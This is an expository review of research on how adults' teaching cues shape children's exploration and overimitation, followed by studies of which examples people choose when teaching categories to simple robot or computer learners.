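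The children saw the same pattern of results from a demonstrator who either claimed to know the toy or seemed not to. They were more likely to copy the whole sequence if the demonstrator claimed to know the toy, and more likely to try a shorter sequence if not. The demonstrator's apparent knowledge is one of several possible reasons why children copy actions that do nothing.

### A block that picks up paperclips

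Children may also use a lesson about one object to predict what others like it will do. Butler and Markman tested this by teaching three- and four-year-olds to call a small wooden block a "blicket". Later, while tidying up, the experimenter said "Look, watch this!" to half of the children and deliberately put the block on a pile of paperclips. With the others, he seemed to drop it there by accident and said "Oops!" Both times, the block picked up some paperclips because it was magnetic. He then gave the child ten more blickets that looked the same but were not magnetic and left the child to play for a minute.

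After the deliberate demonstration, four-year-olds tried to pick up paperclips with the new blickets 9.3 times on average, compared with 2.9 times after the accident. Eight of 16 three-year-olds tried at all after the demonstration, and none of 16 did after the accident. Butler and Markman worried that "Oops!" might have put children off, so they repeated the experiment with another 64 children, with the experimenter saying "Wow!" in both groups. This time four-year-olds averaged 7.6 attempts after the demonstration and 2.8 after the accident, and the number of three-year-olds who tried was 12 of 16 and 5 of 16.

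Teaching increased exploration here, but this need not contradict the results of Bonawitz and colleagues, because the two experiments counted different things. The four-year-olds who kept pressing useless blocks onto paperclips were persisting with the function the adult had shown them, much like the children who kept returning to the squeaker. Butler and Markman argue that teaching can make children more curious, but neither result implies that a lesson makes children look for functions that nobody has mentioned.

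An accident differs from a lesson both in being unintended and in not being addressed to the child. To separate these two differences, Butler and Markman added a group in a 2012 article in which the experimenter placed the block on the paperclips deliberately but without engaging the child. Four-year-olds explored more and made more attempts after "Look, watch this" than after either of the other demonstrations, which did not differ detectably. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern. They could tell a lesson from an accident, as the 2010 experiments had shown, but apparently did not distinguish a lesson from a deliberate action that wasn't addressed to them.

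Butler and Tomasello later found that distinction in children as young as two, but only when the object had a name. They showed 192 German children a magnetic cardboard tube and then gave them three tubes that looked the same but were not magnetic. For half the children, the experimenter mentioned "the doffel" in passing before the demonstration and called the other tubes "doffels" afterwards. The table gives the average number of attempts to pick up paperclips with the non-magnetic tubes, with 16 children in each cell.

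| Age and naming | Taught ("Look!") | Deliberate, child not addressed | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year-olds, tube named | 8.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Two-year-olds, not named | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Three-year-olds, tube named | 9.1 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Three-year-olds, not named | 8.4 | 7.3 | 3.4 |

The difference between the taught and deliberate demonstrations was large at both ages with a name (d = 1.2 and 1.1), but small and not significant without one (d = 0.3 and 0.2).

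Butler and Tomasello think the name mattered for different reasons at each age. Two-year-olds may have needed it to see that the tubes belonged together. Three-year-olds seemed to generalise readily without it, but a name may have suggested to them that adults share knowledge about these objects. If so, when the adult picked up paperclips without comment, the children could infer that this wasn't an important fact about doffels, because she would have pointed out one that was. As with the squeaking toy, the child would be learning from what the adult didn't show.

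The evidence for the three-year-olds' reasoning is thin because it relies on the fall from 7.3 to 4.1 attempts in the middle column. The published figures imply that this fall alone could easily be due to chance (p of about 0.13). In a second experiment with 64 children, however, the name was mentioned only in passing at the start, and nobody applied it to the other tubes. Three-year-olds still generalised more after being taught and two-year-olds did not, as Butler and Tomasello had predicted.

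Three-year-olds may have failed in the earlier study because of its procedure. Butler and Markman's experimenter had openly taught children the word "blicket" before the demonstration, so three-year-olds may still have expected a lesson when he tidied up in silence. In the German study, the adult had not taught the children anything and was clearing away a mess that somebody else had left.

### Repeating the toy experiment

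Two later studies included both a complete lesson and an interrupted one, the fairest comparison in the original experiment. Shneidman and colleagues tested 77 children in the United States with a felt toy they had made for two-year-olds to operate. It had a beeper, a buzzer, a hidden mirror and a hidden duck. Zsoldos and Király tested 148 Hungarian preschoolers of about the same age as the original group, using a new toy with four functions.

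| Study | Share of play on the taught function: complete / interrupted lesson | Kinds of action: complete / interrupted | Other functions found: complete / interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonawitz and colleagues, ages 4 to 6 | 68% / 53% | 4.0 / 5.3 | 0.72 / 1.30 |
| Shneidman and colleagues, age 2 | 66% / 48% | fewer after complete lesson | not compared |
| Zsoldos and Király, ages 4 to 6 | 52% / 29% | 4.4 / 6.2 | 0.72 / 1.34 |

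The main pattern appeared in both replications. For kinds of action, the difference between the complete and interrupted lessons was about d = 0.6, calculated from the Hungarian averages (95% interval roughly 0.1 to 1.1). This is similar to the original difference, and more reliable because each group had 32 children.

Some of the original results replicated less consistently. Playing time did not differ between groups in either repeat. In Zsoldos and Király's planned comparison, the taught group also found fewer other functions than the average of the other groups, but the difference was not significant at the 0.025 threshold they had set because they were making two comparisons (p = 0.044). The taught group did find significantly fewer than the 20 children who saw no demonstration.

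Zsoldos and Király also tested whether a lesson has to begin with the adult showing something. In two further groups, each child played until they found one function of the toy. The experimenter then took the toy away and said either "Super! This is how this toy can be played with!" or just "Super". After the longer comment, children spent 53% of their time on the function they had found, as much as after an ordinary lesson. But they tried 5.8 kinds of action, which was not detectably fewer than the children who had seen no demonstration.

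A teacher who praises a child's discovery hasn't selected that function from all the ones she knows. Children can therefore infer less from her silence about the others, which could explain why these children kept exploring. However, Zsoldos and Király replaced ten children in the discovery groups for being passive, including those who could not or would not find a function, so the children who remained may have been keener explorers. When the researchers combined the groups by instruction, teaching comments also reduced the number of kinds of action children tried, from 6.1 to 5.1. The children's continued exploration is promising for teachers who want to guide children without discouraging them from exploring, but the findings don't rule out that praise restricts exploration.

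Children's conclusions also depend on what the adult demonstrates. Sebree (2026), in *Flexible Minds in Context*, had 220 children aged three to seven watch an adult turn on a toy light by either pressing a button or waving a finger. The adult said either "This is how my toy works" or "I wonder how this toy works". Children tried more kinds of action after seeing the strange wave, and "I wonder" increased this response. This may be because the adult admitted to not knowing everything or because she seemed to be inviting the child to help find out, and we can't tell which from the wording alone.

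### Children who receive fewer lessons

Most of the children in these studies came from places where adults often teach children directly. They might have learned to treat a lesson as complete because their parents and nursery teachers reward them for repeating what they are shown. To test this, Shneidman and colleagues took the felt toy to five Yucatec Mayan villages in Mexico, where parents give fewer direct lessons and expect young children to learn mostly by watching.

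One study compared 36 Mayan children with 30 children from a large American city, all aged two or three. The adult either looked at the child and said what the toy did, or pressed the beeper while talking on the phone. Mayan children tried an average of 4.2 kinds of action after the lesson and 5.4 after the phone call, while American children tried 2.9 after the lesson and 5.5 after the phone call. The effect of the lesson did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.28), though a study of this size could miss a moderate difference. Children therefore probably don't need extensive experience of being taught for a lesson to reduce how much they explore, but such experience could still have some effect.

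Experience may play a role. Among the 17 Mayan children who received the lesson, older ones spent more time on the beeper (r = 0.64), while age made no detectable difference among the American children. Adults in the Mayan communities talk to children more as the children get older, so the older ones may have been more used to being addressed. Shneidman and colleagues treat this as preliminary. The phone call also gave the child no clear reason why the adult was pressing the beeper, so the conditions differed in more than whether she was teaching.

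### Where the cues made no difference

Ostensive cues had less effect on copying. Shneidman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which these cues affected how much American 18-month-olds imitated an adult, but had no such effect on Mayan children of the same age.

Wang and Meltzoff (2020), in *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children*, tested 210 four-year-olds at a preschool in Xuzhou, in five groups of 42. Four groups watched an adult demonstrate four objects, performing three unnecessary actions on each before producing a result. Before ringing a doorbell, for example, she stroked it with a make-up brush. Two of these groups had already played with the objects for 30 seconds. For one of those two groups, and for one of the two that hadn't played with the objects, the adult smiled, made eye contact and spoke warmly. For the others, she kept her eyes on the object and spoke in a neutral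 voice. The fifth group saw no demonstration.

Children who had not handled the objects copied an average of 10.3 of the 12 unnecessary actions with the cues and 9.4 without them. Those who had played with the objects copied 9.0 with the cues and 8.9 without them. Children who saw no demonstration produced 4.7 of the actions by chance. Prior play significantly reduced copying, but the cues had no significant effect on how many actions the children copied, whether they kept them in order or whether they produced the final result.

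Wang and Meltzoff had expected this, because Chinese parents traditionally teach more formally and their children may not rely on smiles and warm voices. But they did not test a Western group with the same objects, so they can't attribute the result to culture. They also cite studies in which Western three- and five-year-olds copied adults who gave no such cues. Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*, also note that young children sometimes take almost any confident, deliberate action on a new object as the right way to use it. Children may therefore reach that conclusion without cues but hold it more firmly when an adult gives them.

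The Chinese study doesn't rule out a modest effect. Its averages imply a d of about 0.2 for the cues, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.5, and children who copied more than 9 of the 12 actions had little room to copy more. Even without the cues, the adult sat opposite the child, demonstrated each object from start to finish and then handed it over, which a four-year-old could recognise as a lesson. The phone call in Mexico and the silent tidying in Germany gave children much less reason to think the adult was teaching them, and in those studies addressing the child did make a difference.

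## Why children copy actions that do nothing

The Chinese preschoolers copied most of an adult's unnecessary actions whether or not she smiled and made eye contact. Psychologists call this overimitation, which means copying demonstrated actions that plainly do nothing to bring about the result. Copying a step is sensible when nobody can see what it does, so most experiments use transparent equipment.

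Children might overimitate because they assume that a teacher chose every step for a reason, but they might also misunderstand the equipment, take the steps to be a rule, or want the adult's approval. Experimenters have to distinguish these explanations before they can treat overimitation as evidence that children are reasoning about a teacher.

### A box with a false ceiling

For *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (2005), Horner and Whiten built two boxes, one opaque and one transparent but otherwise identical. A reward lay in a tube behind a door on the front, and a stick pushed into the tube would bring it out. Before opening the door, the demonstrator removed a bolt from the top of the box and poked the stick into the hole underneath, where it hit a barrier. With the transparent box, an observer could see the stick stop short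 of the tube.

Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 three- and four-year-olds in Scotland had three tries with each box. Half of each group started with the opaque box. The table gives the median share of their pokes that went into the useless top hole.

| | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, transparent box first | 8% | 0% |
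| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, transparent box first | 80% | 75% |

Chimpanzees dropped the useless step once they could see inside the box, and those that started with the transparent box mostly left the step out with the opaque one too. Children copied it with both boxes. In a pilot study, children had told the experimenter that the game was about copying her, so in the main study she said they could do whatever they thought necessary and left the room. Most put the bolt and door back before calling her in, which hid what they had done.

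With only six chimpanzees in each order, these figures are rough. Poking sticks into holes also comes naturally to chimpanzees, so they may have learned where to poke without copying how. But *‘Over-imitation’* (Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, 2019), a review of 54 studies, reports that later studies of apes, including one of orangutans, agree with the original result. A 2023 review, *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, also found no good evidence that apes copy steps they can see are irrelevant.

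*Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver* describes an earlier experiment in which dogs were still copying their owner on the fourth try by touching coloured dots well away from the food. The dogs may have thought that touching the dots would produce more food.

### Warning children about silly steps

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to stop children from copying. They trained 63 three- to five-year-olds with familiar containers, each holding a toy dinosaur. The experimenter added pointless steps, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised children for spotting them. He then included another pointless step while taking a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, told the child to get the turtle out however they wanted, and left.

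Each child tried two of three such objects. Another 62 children had the same training but saw no demonstration of the new objects. The published odds ratios for copying (147, 21.9 and 5.1) and the test statistics imply that, after a demonstration, about 95% of children performed the useless step on the first object and about half did on each of the other two. Without a demonstration, the rates ranged from about 4% to just under 20%. Children who had done best in the training copied as much as the rest.

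The experimenter then said the study was over, gave the child a prize and, pretending to be in a hurry, asked for help checking that the turtles were back in place. On the first object, copying fell by about half but was still four times as common as among children who had seen no demonstration. On two other objects, it did not fall detectably. Some children may have stopped because the game was over, and others may have forgotten the step.

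The experimenter explicitly warned 29 new children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them to leave it out. Judging from the statistics, about 80% still copied the useless step on the first object. The drop from 95% could be due to chance, but only about 15 children tried each object after the warning, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

Lyons and colleagues conclude that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on a new object as causes of the result. Their most direct evidence comes from an object in two halves, with the useless step on one half and the turtle in the other. Children often copied the step when a connector joined the halves. When a gap separated the halves, they performed it no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. Even young infants expect objects to affect each other only by touching, so a gap should stop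 children from mistaking the step for a cause, but it should make no difference to a child who copies for fun or to please. The result is important but fragile, since it comes from 29 children and only just reached significance (p = 0.04).

Studies have not consistently found that children keep copying unnecessary actions after they think the experiment is over. In a 2015 study by McGuigan and Robertson, most three- and four-year-olds copied the unnecessary actions during the experiment but switched to the efficient method once they thought it was over.

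### Causes and rules

Children probably copy some useless actions because they misunderstand the mechanism. In *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (2021), children copied more when the demonstrator used the same tool for the useless and useful steps, which makes the useless steps look more relevant.

But many children seem to know that the step does nothing. Hoehl and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Kenward and colleagues in which five-year-olds could explain the useful step but often said they didn't know why they would perform the useless one. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, tested 94 five- to eight-year-olds with simple, familiar objects. Those who copied a useless action were more likely to call it silly afterwards. Copying also increased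 with age, as it does in most studies, though it should decrease if children copied only because they misunderstood the equipment.

In a milder version of the causal account, children copy everything at first because most deliberate actions have some purpose, then drop the actions that turn out to be unnecessary. *Face-to-face learning enhances the social transmission of information* found a small decline in this copying among children and adults opening a puzzle box. They performed 46% of the model's unnecessary actions on their first try and 38% on their third.

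Children may instead think that the useless step is part of how people ought to do the task. The best evidence is that in experiments where a puppet leaves the step out, preschoolers often protest and call this wrong, even when the puppet has already got the reward. A child who had only misjudged the mechanism would have no reason to object by then. Children also copy more when an adult presents the actions as a convention, and less when the useless step would destroy something valuable belonging to the experimenter. However, this account does not easily explain why a gap between the two objects stopped children from copying, because a rule could apply equally well with the gap there.

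### Copying to be liked

Children might also copy because they want to be like the adult or get along with them. In a 2011 study by Nielsen and Blank, four- and five-year-olds watched one adult open a box efficiently and another add useless steps. One adult then left, and the other handed over the box. Children tended to copy the useless steps only if the adult who had performed them was still there. But they may simply have used the method of whoever gave them the box.

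In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021), children who had seen only one method copied useless steps equally from a kind adult and an unkind one, which suggests that affection is not their main motive. They favoured the kind adult only after the unkind one had shown them a different way to get the reward. A wish to be liked also gives children little reason to correct a puppet, unless they think the adult wants everyone to do the task the same way.

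### What a teacher's extra step would mean

A pedagogical learner would have another reason to copy. Suppose a child thinks there is a 10% chance that tapping the top of a box is necessary. Tapping takes 1 point of effort and the reward is worth 10. If the tap is necessary, a demonstrator who knows how the box works will almost certainly do it. How much the child learns from seeing the tap therefore depends on how often the demonstrator would do it if it were useless.

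With λ = 1, the doing formula gives someone who is only doing the task a 27% chance of adding a useless tap, because the tap takes so little effort. Someone showing the task has another reason to leave it out, since it would mislead the learner. With α = 10, the showing formula gives a 3% chance.

| What the child assumes about the demonstrator | Chance of a useless tap | Belief that the tap is necessary after seeing it |
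|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know which steps matter | Same as for a necessary tap | 10% |
| Knows, and is only doing the task | 27% | 29% |
| Knows, and is showing the task | 3% | 78% |

Under these assumptions, the tap is strong evidence of a hidden reason only if the demonstrator is both informed and showing. But a child who thinks people rarely waste effort can reach the same conclusion without a teacher. If λ is 0.25, an informed person who is only doing the task adds a useless tap about 2% of the time, and seeing a tap raises the child's belief in a hidden reason to 86%.

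If this reasoning drives overimitation, children should copy less from someone who doesn't know the task or isn't addressing them. In a 2012 experiment by Wood and colleagues, five-year-olds copied people who said they didn't know the task about as much as people who said they did. They copied adults more than they copied other children, so they may have judged knowledge by age instead. Preschoolers in a study by Buchsbaum and colleagues did take claimed knowledge into account, but they couldn't look inside to see which steps mattered and had to judge from the pattern of successes and failures.

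Addressing the child doesn't seem essential either. In experiments by Hoehl and colleagues in 2014, five-year-olds first saw an adult use several useless steps to get a token out of a box. They copied these steps about as often from a stranger who ignored them as from an adult who had played with them and spoke to them during the demonstration. Marsh and colleagues found that the older children in their study copied more when the demonstrator did not make eye contact.

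The 2014 experiments do support a smaller role for teaching. After one adult had used some useless steps to get a token out, a second adult got one out without those steps. If the first adult had addressed the children, they dropped the useless steps when the second adult also addressed them, but kept the steps when the second adult ignored them. So children may give more weight to a demonstration meant for them when they have to choose between two methods.

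### A stranger at the zoo

In a laboratory, even an adult who ignores the child can seem to be teaching, because the child knows that somebody arranged the event. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, avoided this by putting a transparent puzzle box among the public games at Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor started playing with the game next to it, a researcher posing as another visitor removed a bolt from the box, poked a probe into the useless top hole, then opened the front door and took out a note. She laughed as she read it, put everything back and walked away.

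Of the 100 children and adults who had watched her and then got the note out themselves, 84 performed all or part of the useless sequence, compared with 18 of the 121 visitors who had not seen her (odds ratio 30). The rates did not differ detectably between younger children, older children and adults. All the visitors later said they had not known they were in an experiment and had thought she was another visitor.

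The comparison has two weaknesses. Assignment was not fully random, because visitors who reached the box before the researcher could start were put in the group with no demonstration. The two researchers who recorded what people did also knew what each visitor had seen. Neither problem is likely to explain a difference between 84% and 15%.

Most of these visitors copied even though nobody was teaching them and they had no reason to think anyone was. Overimitation therefore can't be caused only by the assumption that a teacher chose each step. The zoo study doesn't rule out the broader inference that someone who succeeds at a task probably had a reason for each step. Whiten and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which people copy everything because doing so is usually a good way to learn what works. They argue that visitors had little reason to see the stranger's method as a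 custom, since they saw only one person use the box once.

### Adults who have seen an easier way

Adults may also copy steps they know are useless. In *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* (McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook, 2012), 84 adults watched two people open a similar transparent box. Either both demonstrators added five useless actions, or one did and the other went straight to the reward. Participants who saw only the inefficient method copied an average of 3.7 of the five actions, compared with 1.0 for those who saw both methods. Whether the demonstrators stayed in the room made no detectable difference, unlike in Nielsen and Blank's study of children.

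This fits the idea that one efficient demonstration is enough to show that the extra steps aren't needed. But in a second experiment, another 31 students saw three inefficient demonstrations and one efficient one, and still copied an average of 2.8 useless actions. An experimenter then pointed to a second box, said it was for the next participant and asked the students to check whether the reward was inside. The average number of useless actions fell from 3.2 to 0.5 among students who had seen four different demonstrators, and from 2.4 to 0.1 among those who had seen two, one of whom gave all three inefficient demonstrations.

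The students clearly knew how to open the box efficiently, so McGuigan and colleagues conclude that they were conforming to the majority. Adults at the zoo copied with no experimenter to please, but they had seen only one method and had never tried the box. Adults may therefore copy for information when they have no better source, and to fit in when they already know an efficient method.

### From the Kalahari to the Congo Basin

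Nielsen and colleagues compared preschoolers in Brisbane with San children in southern Africa and Aboriginal Australian children. The review *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* reports that the San and Aboriginal children overimitated as often as the Brisbane children. Nielsen and colleagues suggested that overimitation might be a universal human trait.

Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, thought this conclusion was premature, because the San and Aboriginal communities had long been in close contact with Western society. They tested two neighbouring peoples in the Central African Republic who had much less contact with it, the Aka, who hunt and gather, and the Ngandu, who farm. A local man said "Watch me" and demonstrated a transparent box three times, performing four useless actions and then two useful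 ones. He was watched by 19 Aka children and 20 Ngandu children, all aged four to seven, and 10 Aka adults.

Among those who got the reward, 60% of Aka children focused on the result instead of copying the method, compared with 15% of Ngandu children and 11% of Aka adults. Berl and Hewlett put the figure for Western children of a similar age at 0%. The groups were small, but the Aka children's results suggest that not all children overimitate automatically from the age of three or four. Most of the Aka children did not copy the method even though the demonstrator had addressed them directly, which clearly signaled that he was showing them something.

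The two groups of children might differ because the Ngandu have formal lessons, or because they place more emphasis on respect for elders. Either could teach children to follow an adult's method closely. Parents' attitudes may matter elsewhere too. Hoehl and colleagues cite research in which parents in Vanuatu were more likely than American parents to see conformity as intelligent and good behaviour. Children in Vanuatu also copied more than American children when the adult presented the task as practical, but both groups copied a lot when the adult presented it as a convention.

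### Why the rates vary so much

Hoehl and colleagues conclude that no single motive explains all the results. They propose that children copy useless steps when they feel social pressure, and otherwise copy less if something draws their attention to the most efficient way to get the reward. In a 2018 study by Schleihauf and colleagues, for example, five-year-olds first learned the efficient method and then saw another adult add useless actions. They performed those actions no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. This proposal also explains why children in some studies copied actions on unconnected objects, since the adult often stayed to watch or used language that suggested a rule.

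Recent studies have varied who gives the demonstration. In *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025) found that 58% of children copied a useless action after seeing one person perform the task and 49% after seeing two people do it together, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, Marin, Richert and Fong (2026) cite a 2025 study by Hu and Li in which an efficient demonstration by a robot did not reduce overimitation in five- and six-year-olds. They also cite newer experiments in which parents and teachers demonstrated, with mixed results.

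Marin and colleagues warn that such results are hard to compare. Many researchers record only whether a child performed the useless action, so a child who taps a box once gets the same score as one who copies all three of the adult's taps. Children also ask questions during the task, and researchers rarely report how the experimenter answered. A reply such as "do it however you want" could change what the child thinks the adult expects.

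The teaching explanation needs a more specific test. Experimenters could use the same transparent box and vary whether the demonstrator knows how it works or is visibly trying it for the first time, and whether the demonstrator addresses the child or acts alone. If children reason as in the tapping example, they should copy most when the demonstrator knows how the box works and addresses them, and much less when either condition is missing.

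## Which examples people choose when they teach a category

An adult teaching a child to open a puzzle box can show the whole procedure. Someone teaching a category, such as "junk email" or "poisonous mushroom", can't show every example and has to choose a few. For some simple learners, computer scientists can work out which examples are best and compare them with the ones people choose. People usually choose different ones, either because they teach badly or because they have a different learner in mind.

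### Two examples beside the boundary

Suppose a teacher lines up objects by how easy they are to pick up with one hand, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (very easy), and everything beyond some threshold counts as "graspable". The learner knows there is a threshold but not where it is. If the teacher labels an object at 0.2 "not graspable" and one at 0.9 "graspable", the threshold could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9. This range is the version space, computer scientists' term for the set of concepts that still fit all the examples.

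The teacher can narrow the possibilities fastest by showing the closest object on each side of the threshold. No other object lies between these two, so only one way of sorting the objects remains. The teaching dimension of a concept is the smallest number of labelled examples that leaves a learner only one possible concept. For a threshold it is usually 2, or 1 if all the objects belong on the same side. This measure assumes that the learner takes the examples literally.

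An easy-to-hard curriculum instead starts with clear cases, such as a toothbrush and a building, and moves towards the doubtful ones. *How Do Humans Teach* (Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, 2011) cites a study in which Japanese listeners learned to tell the English "r" from "l" better if they first heard exaggerated versions of the two sounds. Machine-learning researchers also use such curricula, because starting with easy examples can keep a program from settling on a poor solution.

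### Teaching a robot what can be grasped

To find out which approach people take, Khan and colleagues asked 31 people to teach a humanlike robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant arranged photographs of everyday objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and wrote a label on the back of each photograph. They then left the room, supposedly so that the robot could study the layout without seeing the labels. When they returned, they held up photographs one at a time and told the robot whether each object was graspable, using as few photographs as they felt necessary.

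The robot only turned its gaze towards movement, which kept its behaviour the same for every participant. The participants didn't know that it could not learn from or respond to their teaching. The study therefore shows which examples people choose when they get no feedback, but not whether those examples would have helped a learner.

Twenty people began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with some other object. Nobody began at or near the boundary. When Khan and colleagues asked why, most people said they wanted to start with clear examples. People used about eight cards on average, although two would have been enough for a learner looking for a threshold on this line.

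Fourteen people followed the "extreme" strategy, starting with a clear example of each kind and working towards the boundary from both sides. Another 14 followed a linear strategy, moving along the line from one end towards the other. The remaining three showed only graspable objects. All three were among the 16 participants who could speak freely, while the other 15 could say only "graspable" or "not graspable". The three explained to the robot why their objects were graspable, so they may have felt no need for counterexamples. Khan and colleagues report a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.04), but an exact test, which is safer with such small numbers, gives p ≈ 0.23.

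The line between the first two strategies is also rough. The researchers counted a lesson as extreme if its first two cards had different labels, but they moved two people into that group by hand. Without this change, the split would presumably have been 12 to 16. They conclude that people follow an easy-to-hard curriculum. Nearly everyone did begin with easy cases, but a linear lesson goes through the hard cases in the middle and then finishes with easy ones at the other end.

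### Why clear examples might be better

Khan and colleagues defend the extreme strategy by pointing out that real objects differ in many ways, and a learner may not know which difference matters. Suppose the teacher shows a melon just small enough to pick up and a pumpkin just too big. They are almost equally graspable but differ in colour, so the learner may conclude that people can pick up green things. A toothbrush and a building also differ in colour, but they differ so much in graspability that the learner is more likely to notice that difference.

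To make this precise, they put every feature on a scale from 0 to 1 and set the true threshold for graspability at 1/2. The learner considers rules that use one feature and one threshold, and picks at random from those that fit the two examples. The chance that it then misclassifies a new object is

R = ((1/2 − b)² + (a − 1/2)² + c) / (2(a − b + c))

Here a is the graspability of the positive example, b is the graspability of the negative one, and c is the sum of the differences between them on all the irrelevant features.

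The formula averages the share of objects misclassified over the rules the learner might pick. A rule about graspability can put the threshold anywhere between b and a, a range of length a − b. A threshold at θ misclassifies a share |θ − 1/2| of all objects, and adding this up over the range gives half of (1/2 − b)² + (a − 1/2)². Rules about irrelevant features cover ranges with a total length of c and are wrong half the time, which adds c/2. Dividing the sum by the total length, a − b + c, gives R.

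Two random objects differ by 1/3 on average on each feature, so nine irrelevant features give an expected c of 3.

| Pair of examples | Error with c = 3 | Error with c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the boundary (a and b both close to 0.5) | 0.50 | close to 0 |
| Just inside the extremes (a = 0.94, b = 0.06) | 0.4365 | 0.22 |
| At the extremes (a = 1, b = 0) | 0.4375 | 0.25 |

With c = 3, a learner who sees the boundary pair can do little better than guess, because nearly every rule that fits the pair is about an irrelevant feature. Many more rules about graspability fit the extreme pair. Most of them put the threshold in the wrong place, but even these are better than a rule about colour. The best symmetric pair is just inside the extremes, but it is only negligibly better than they are. With c = 0, the learner can be wrong only about where the threshold is, so the boundary pair is best.

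Extreme examples help this learner only modestly, since it still makes mistakes about 44% of the time. It needs more examples, and they should gradually move inwards. With one example of each kind, any irrelevant feature can separate the two kinds. The chance that an irrelevant feature separates them falls to one in three with two examples of each, and to one in 35 with four of each. As fewer irrelevant features separate the examples, c shrinks and the best pair moves towards the boundary. The table shows this for nine irrelevant features, using the expected value of c at each stage.

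| Examples shown, including the new pair | Expected c | Best new pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | 0.06 and 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.18 and 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.30 and 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.39 and 0.61 |

The version spaces of people who used the extreme strategy shrank in a broadly similar way. But nobody knows how many irrelevant features the teachers had in mind, so Khan and colleagues drew curves for several possible numbers, some of which fitted reasonably well.

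The cover story also fits poorly with this explanation. Participants were told that the robot had studied the cards laid out in order of graspability, so those who believed this had some reason to think it already knew which feature mattered. The researchers suggest that people may have unknowingly assumed it didn't. The model also assumes that teachers ignore irrelevant features when they choose examples. If a teacher could find two objects that differed only in graspability, c would be close to zero and the boundary pair would be best again. There were few such pairs among the photographs of food, furniture and animals.

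### Teaching a price limit

If this explanation is right, people should start at the boundary when there are no irrelevant features. Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016) came close to testing this in *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*. People recruited online taught a robot assistant which car prices were acceptable. In one version, the limit was $19,000 on a scale from $10,000 to $30,000. In the other, acceptable prices ran from $1,260 to $1,360 on a scale from $500 to $1,500. Participants knew the robot was looking for a single limit or a single range, and the instructions asked them to make it clear with as few examples as possible.

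Two examples are enough to teach the limit ($19,000 is acceptable and $19,001 is not), and four are enough to teach the range. The table covers people who chose all their own examples and had no training.

| Lesson | Price limit (38 people) | Price range (37 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient set and nothing else | 12 | 12 |
| Sufficient, with unnecessary extras | 11 | 3 |
| Stopped before only one answer was left | 15 | 22 |

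Including those who then added extra examples, 20 people began with the smallest sufficient set for the limit and 15 for the range. Nobody in the graspability study had started near the boundary, so the contrast fits Khan and colleagues' prediction. But the price task also differed in that prices are exact numbers and the instructions said the buyer couldn't afford even $1 more, which almost reveals the second example. Suh and colleagues also excluded anyone who had mislabelled a price, so the counts come from fairly careful participants.

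They divide teachers into three types. An optimal teacher gives the smallest sufficient set of examples. A seed teacher falls short of this but gives at least one positive example from every region that contains any. Everyone else is a naive teacher. Seed examples spare the computer a search, since a computer that chooses its own questions may take a long time to find a narrow range. In the second task, the computer needed 14 questions to find its first acceptable price and 26 to finish.

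Suh and colleagues therefore let people give up to two examples for the limit, or four for the range, before the computer took over and asked questions until it had determined the answer. This took an average of 6.6 labelled prices for the limit and 13.1 for the range, compared with 14 and 26 when the computer asked all the questions. Useless examples do little harm here, because they add at most two or four prices to the number the computer would need on its own. More people taught optimally in groups that first saw the best examples for a different price. A step-by-step explanation of how the robot learned helped more than the worked examples alone.

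Some of the lessons that stopped too early may have suited another learner. Someone who says only that $1,260 and $1,360 are acceptable has not ruled out a wider range. A pedagogical learner would still understand, much as it would from opposite corners in the rectangle game, because a teacher with a wider range in mind would have named its ends. The published counts don't make clear how many incomplete lessons took this form. Extra examples can make sense too. After giving the two boundary prices, one participant added a lower price "to show you can go down". The robot already knew this, but the example could help a learner that had never heard of a price limit.

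The smallest set of examples doesn't necessarily take the least work either. In the range task, people supplied about three labels a minute when they had to think of the prices themselves and 17 when the computer chose them. Both kinds of session lasted about a minute.

### Five examples of a house

Categories with several relevant features are harder to teach. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people were asked to teach a robot what a "house" was by placing one paper shape above another. Each piece had a colour, a shape and a size, so there were six features. Three mattered, because the top piece had to be a pink triangle and the bottom piece a square.

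After one example of a house, 64 rules are possible, since each of the six features may or may not matter. The best second example is another house with all three irrelevant features changed, which leaves eight rules. Three near misses, each with a different relevant feature wrong, then reduce the number to four, two and finally one. The shortest complete lesson therefore has five examples.

Twenty-two of the 24 people began with a house. Only two showed a second kind of house different enough to rule out seven eighths of the remaining rules at once, and only about a third of the counterexamples were as informative as they could have been. Six people left the robot with a single rule, using about 11 examples on average. But because the robot went by a majority vote of the remaining rules, 14 people taught it well enough to classify every shape correctly.

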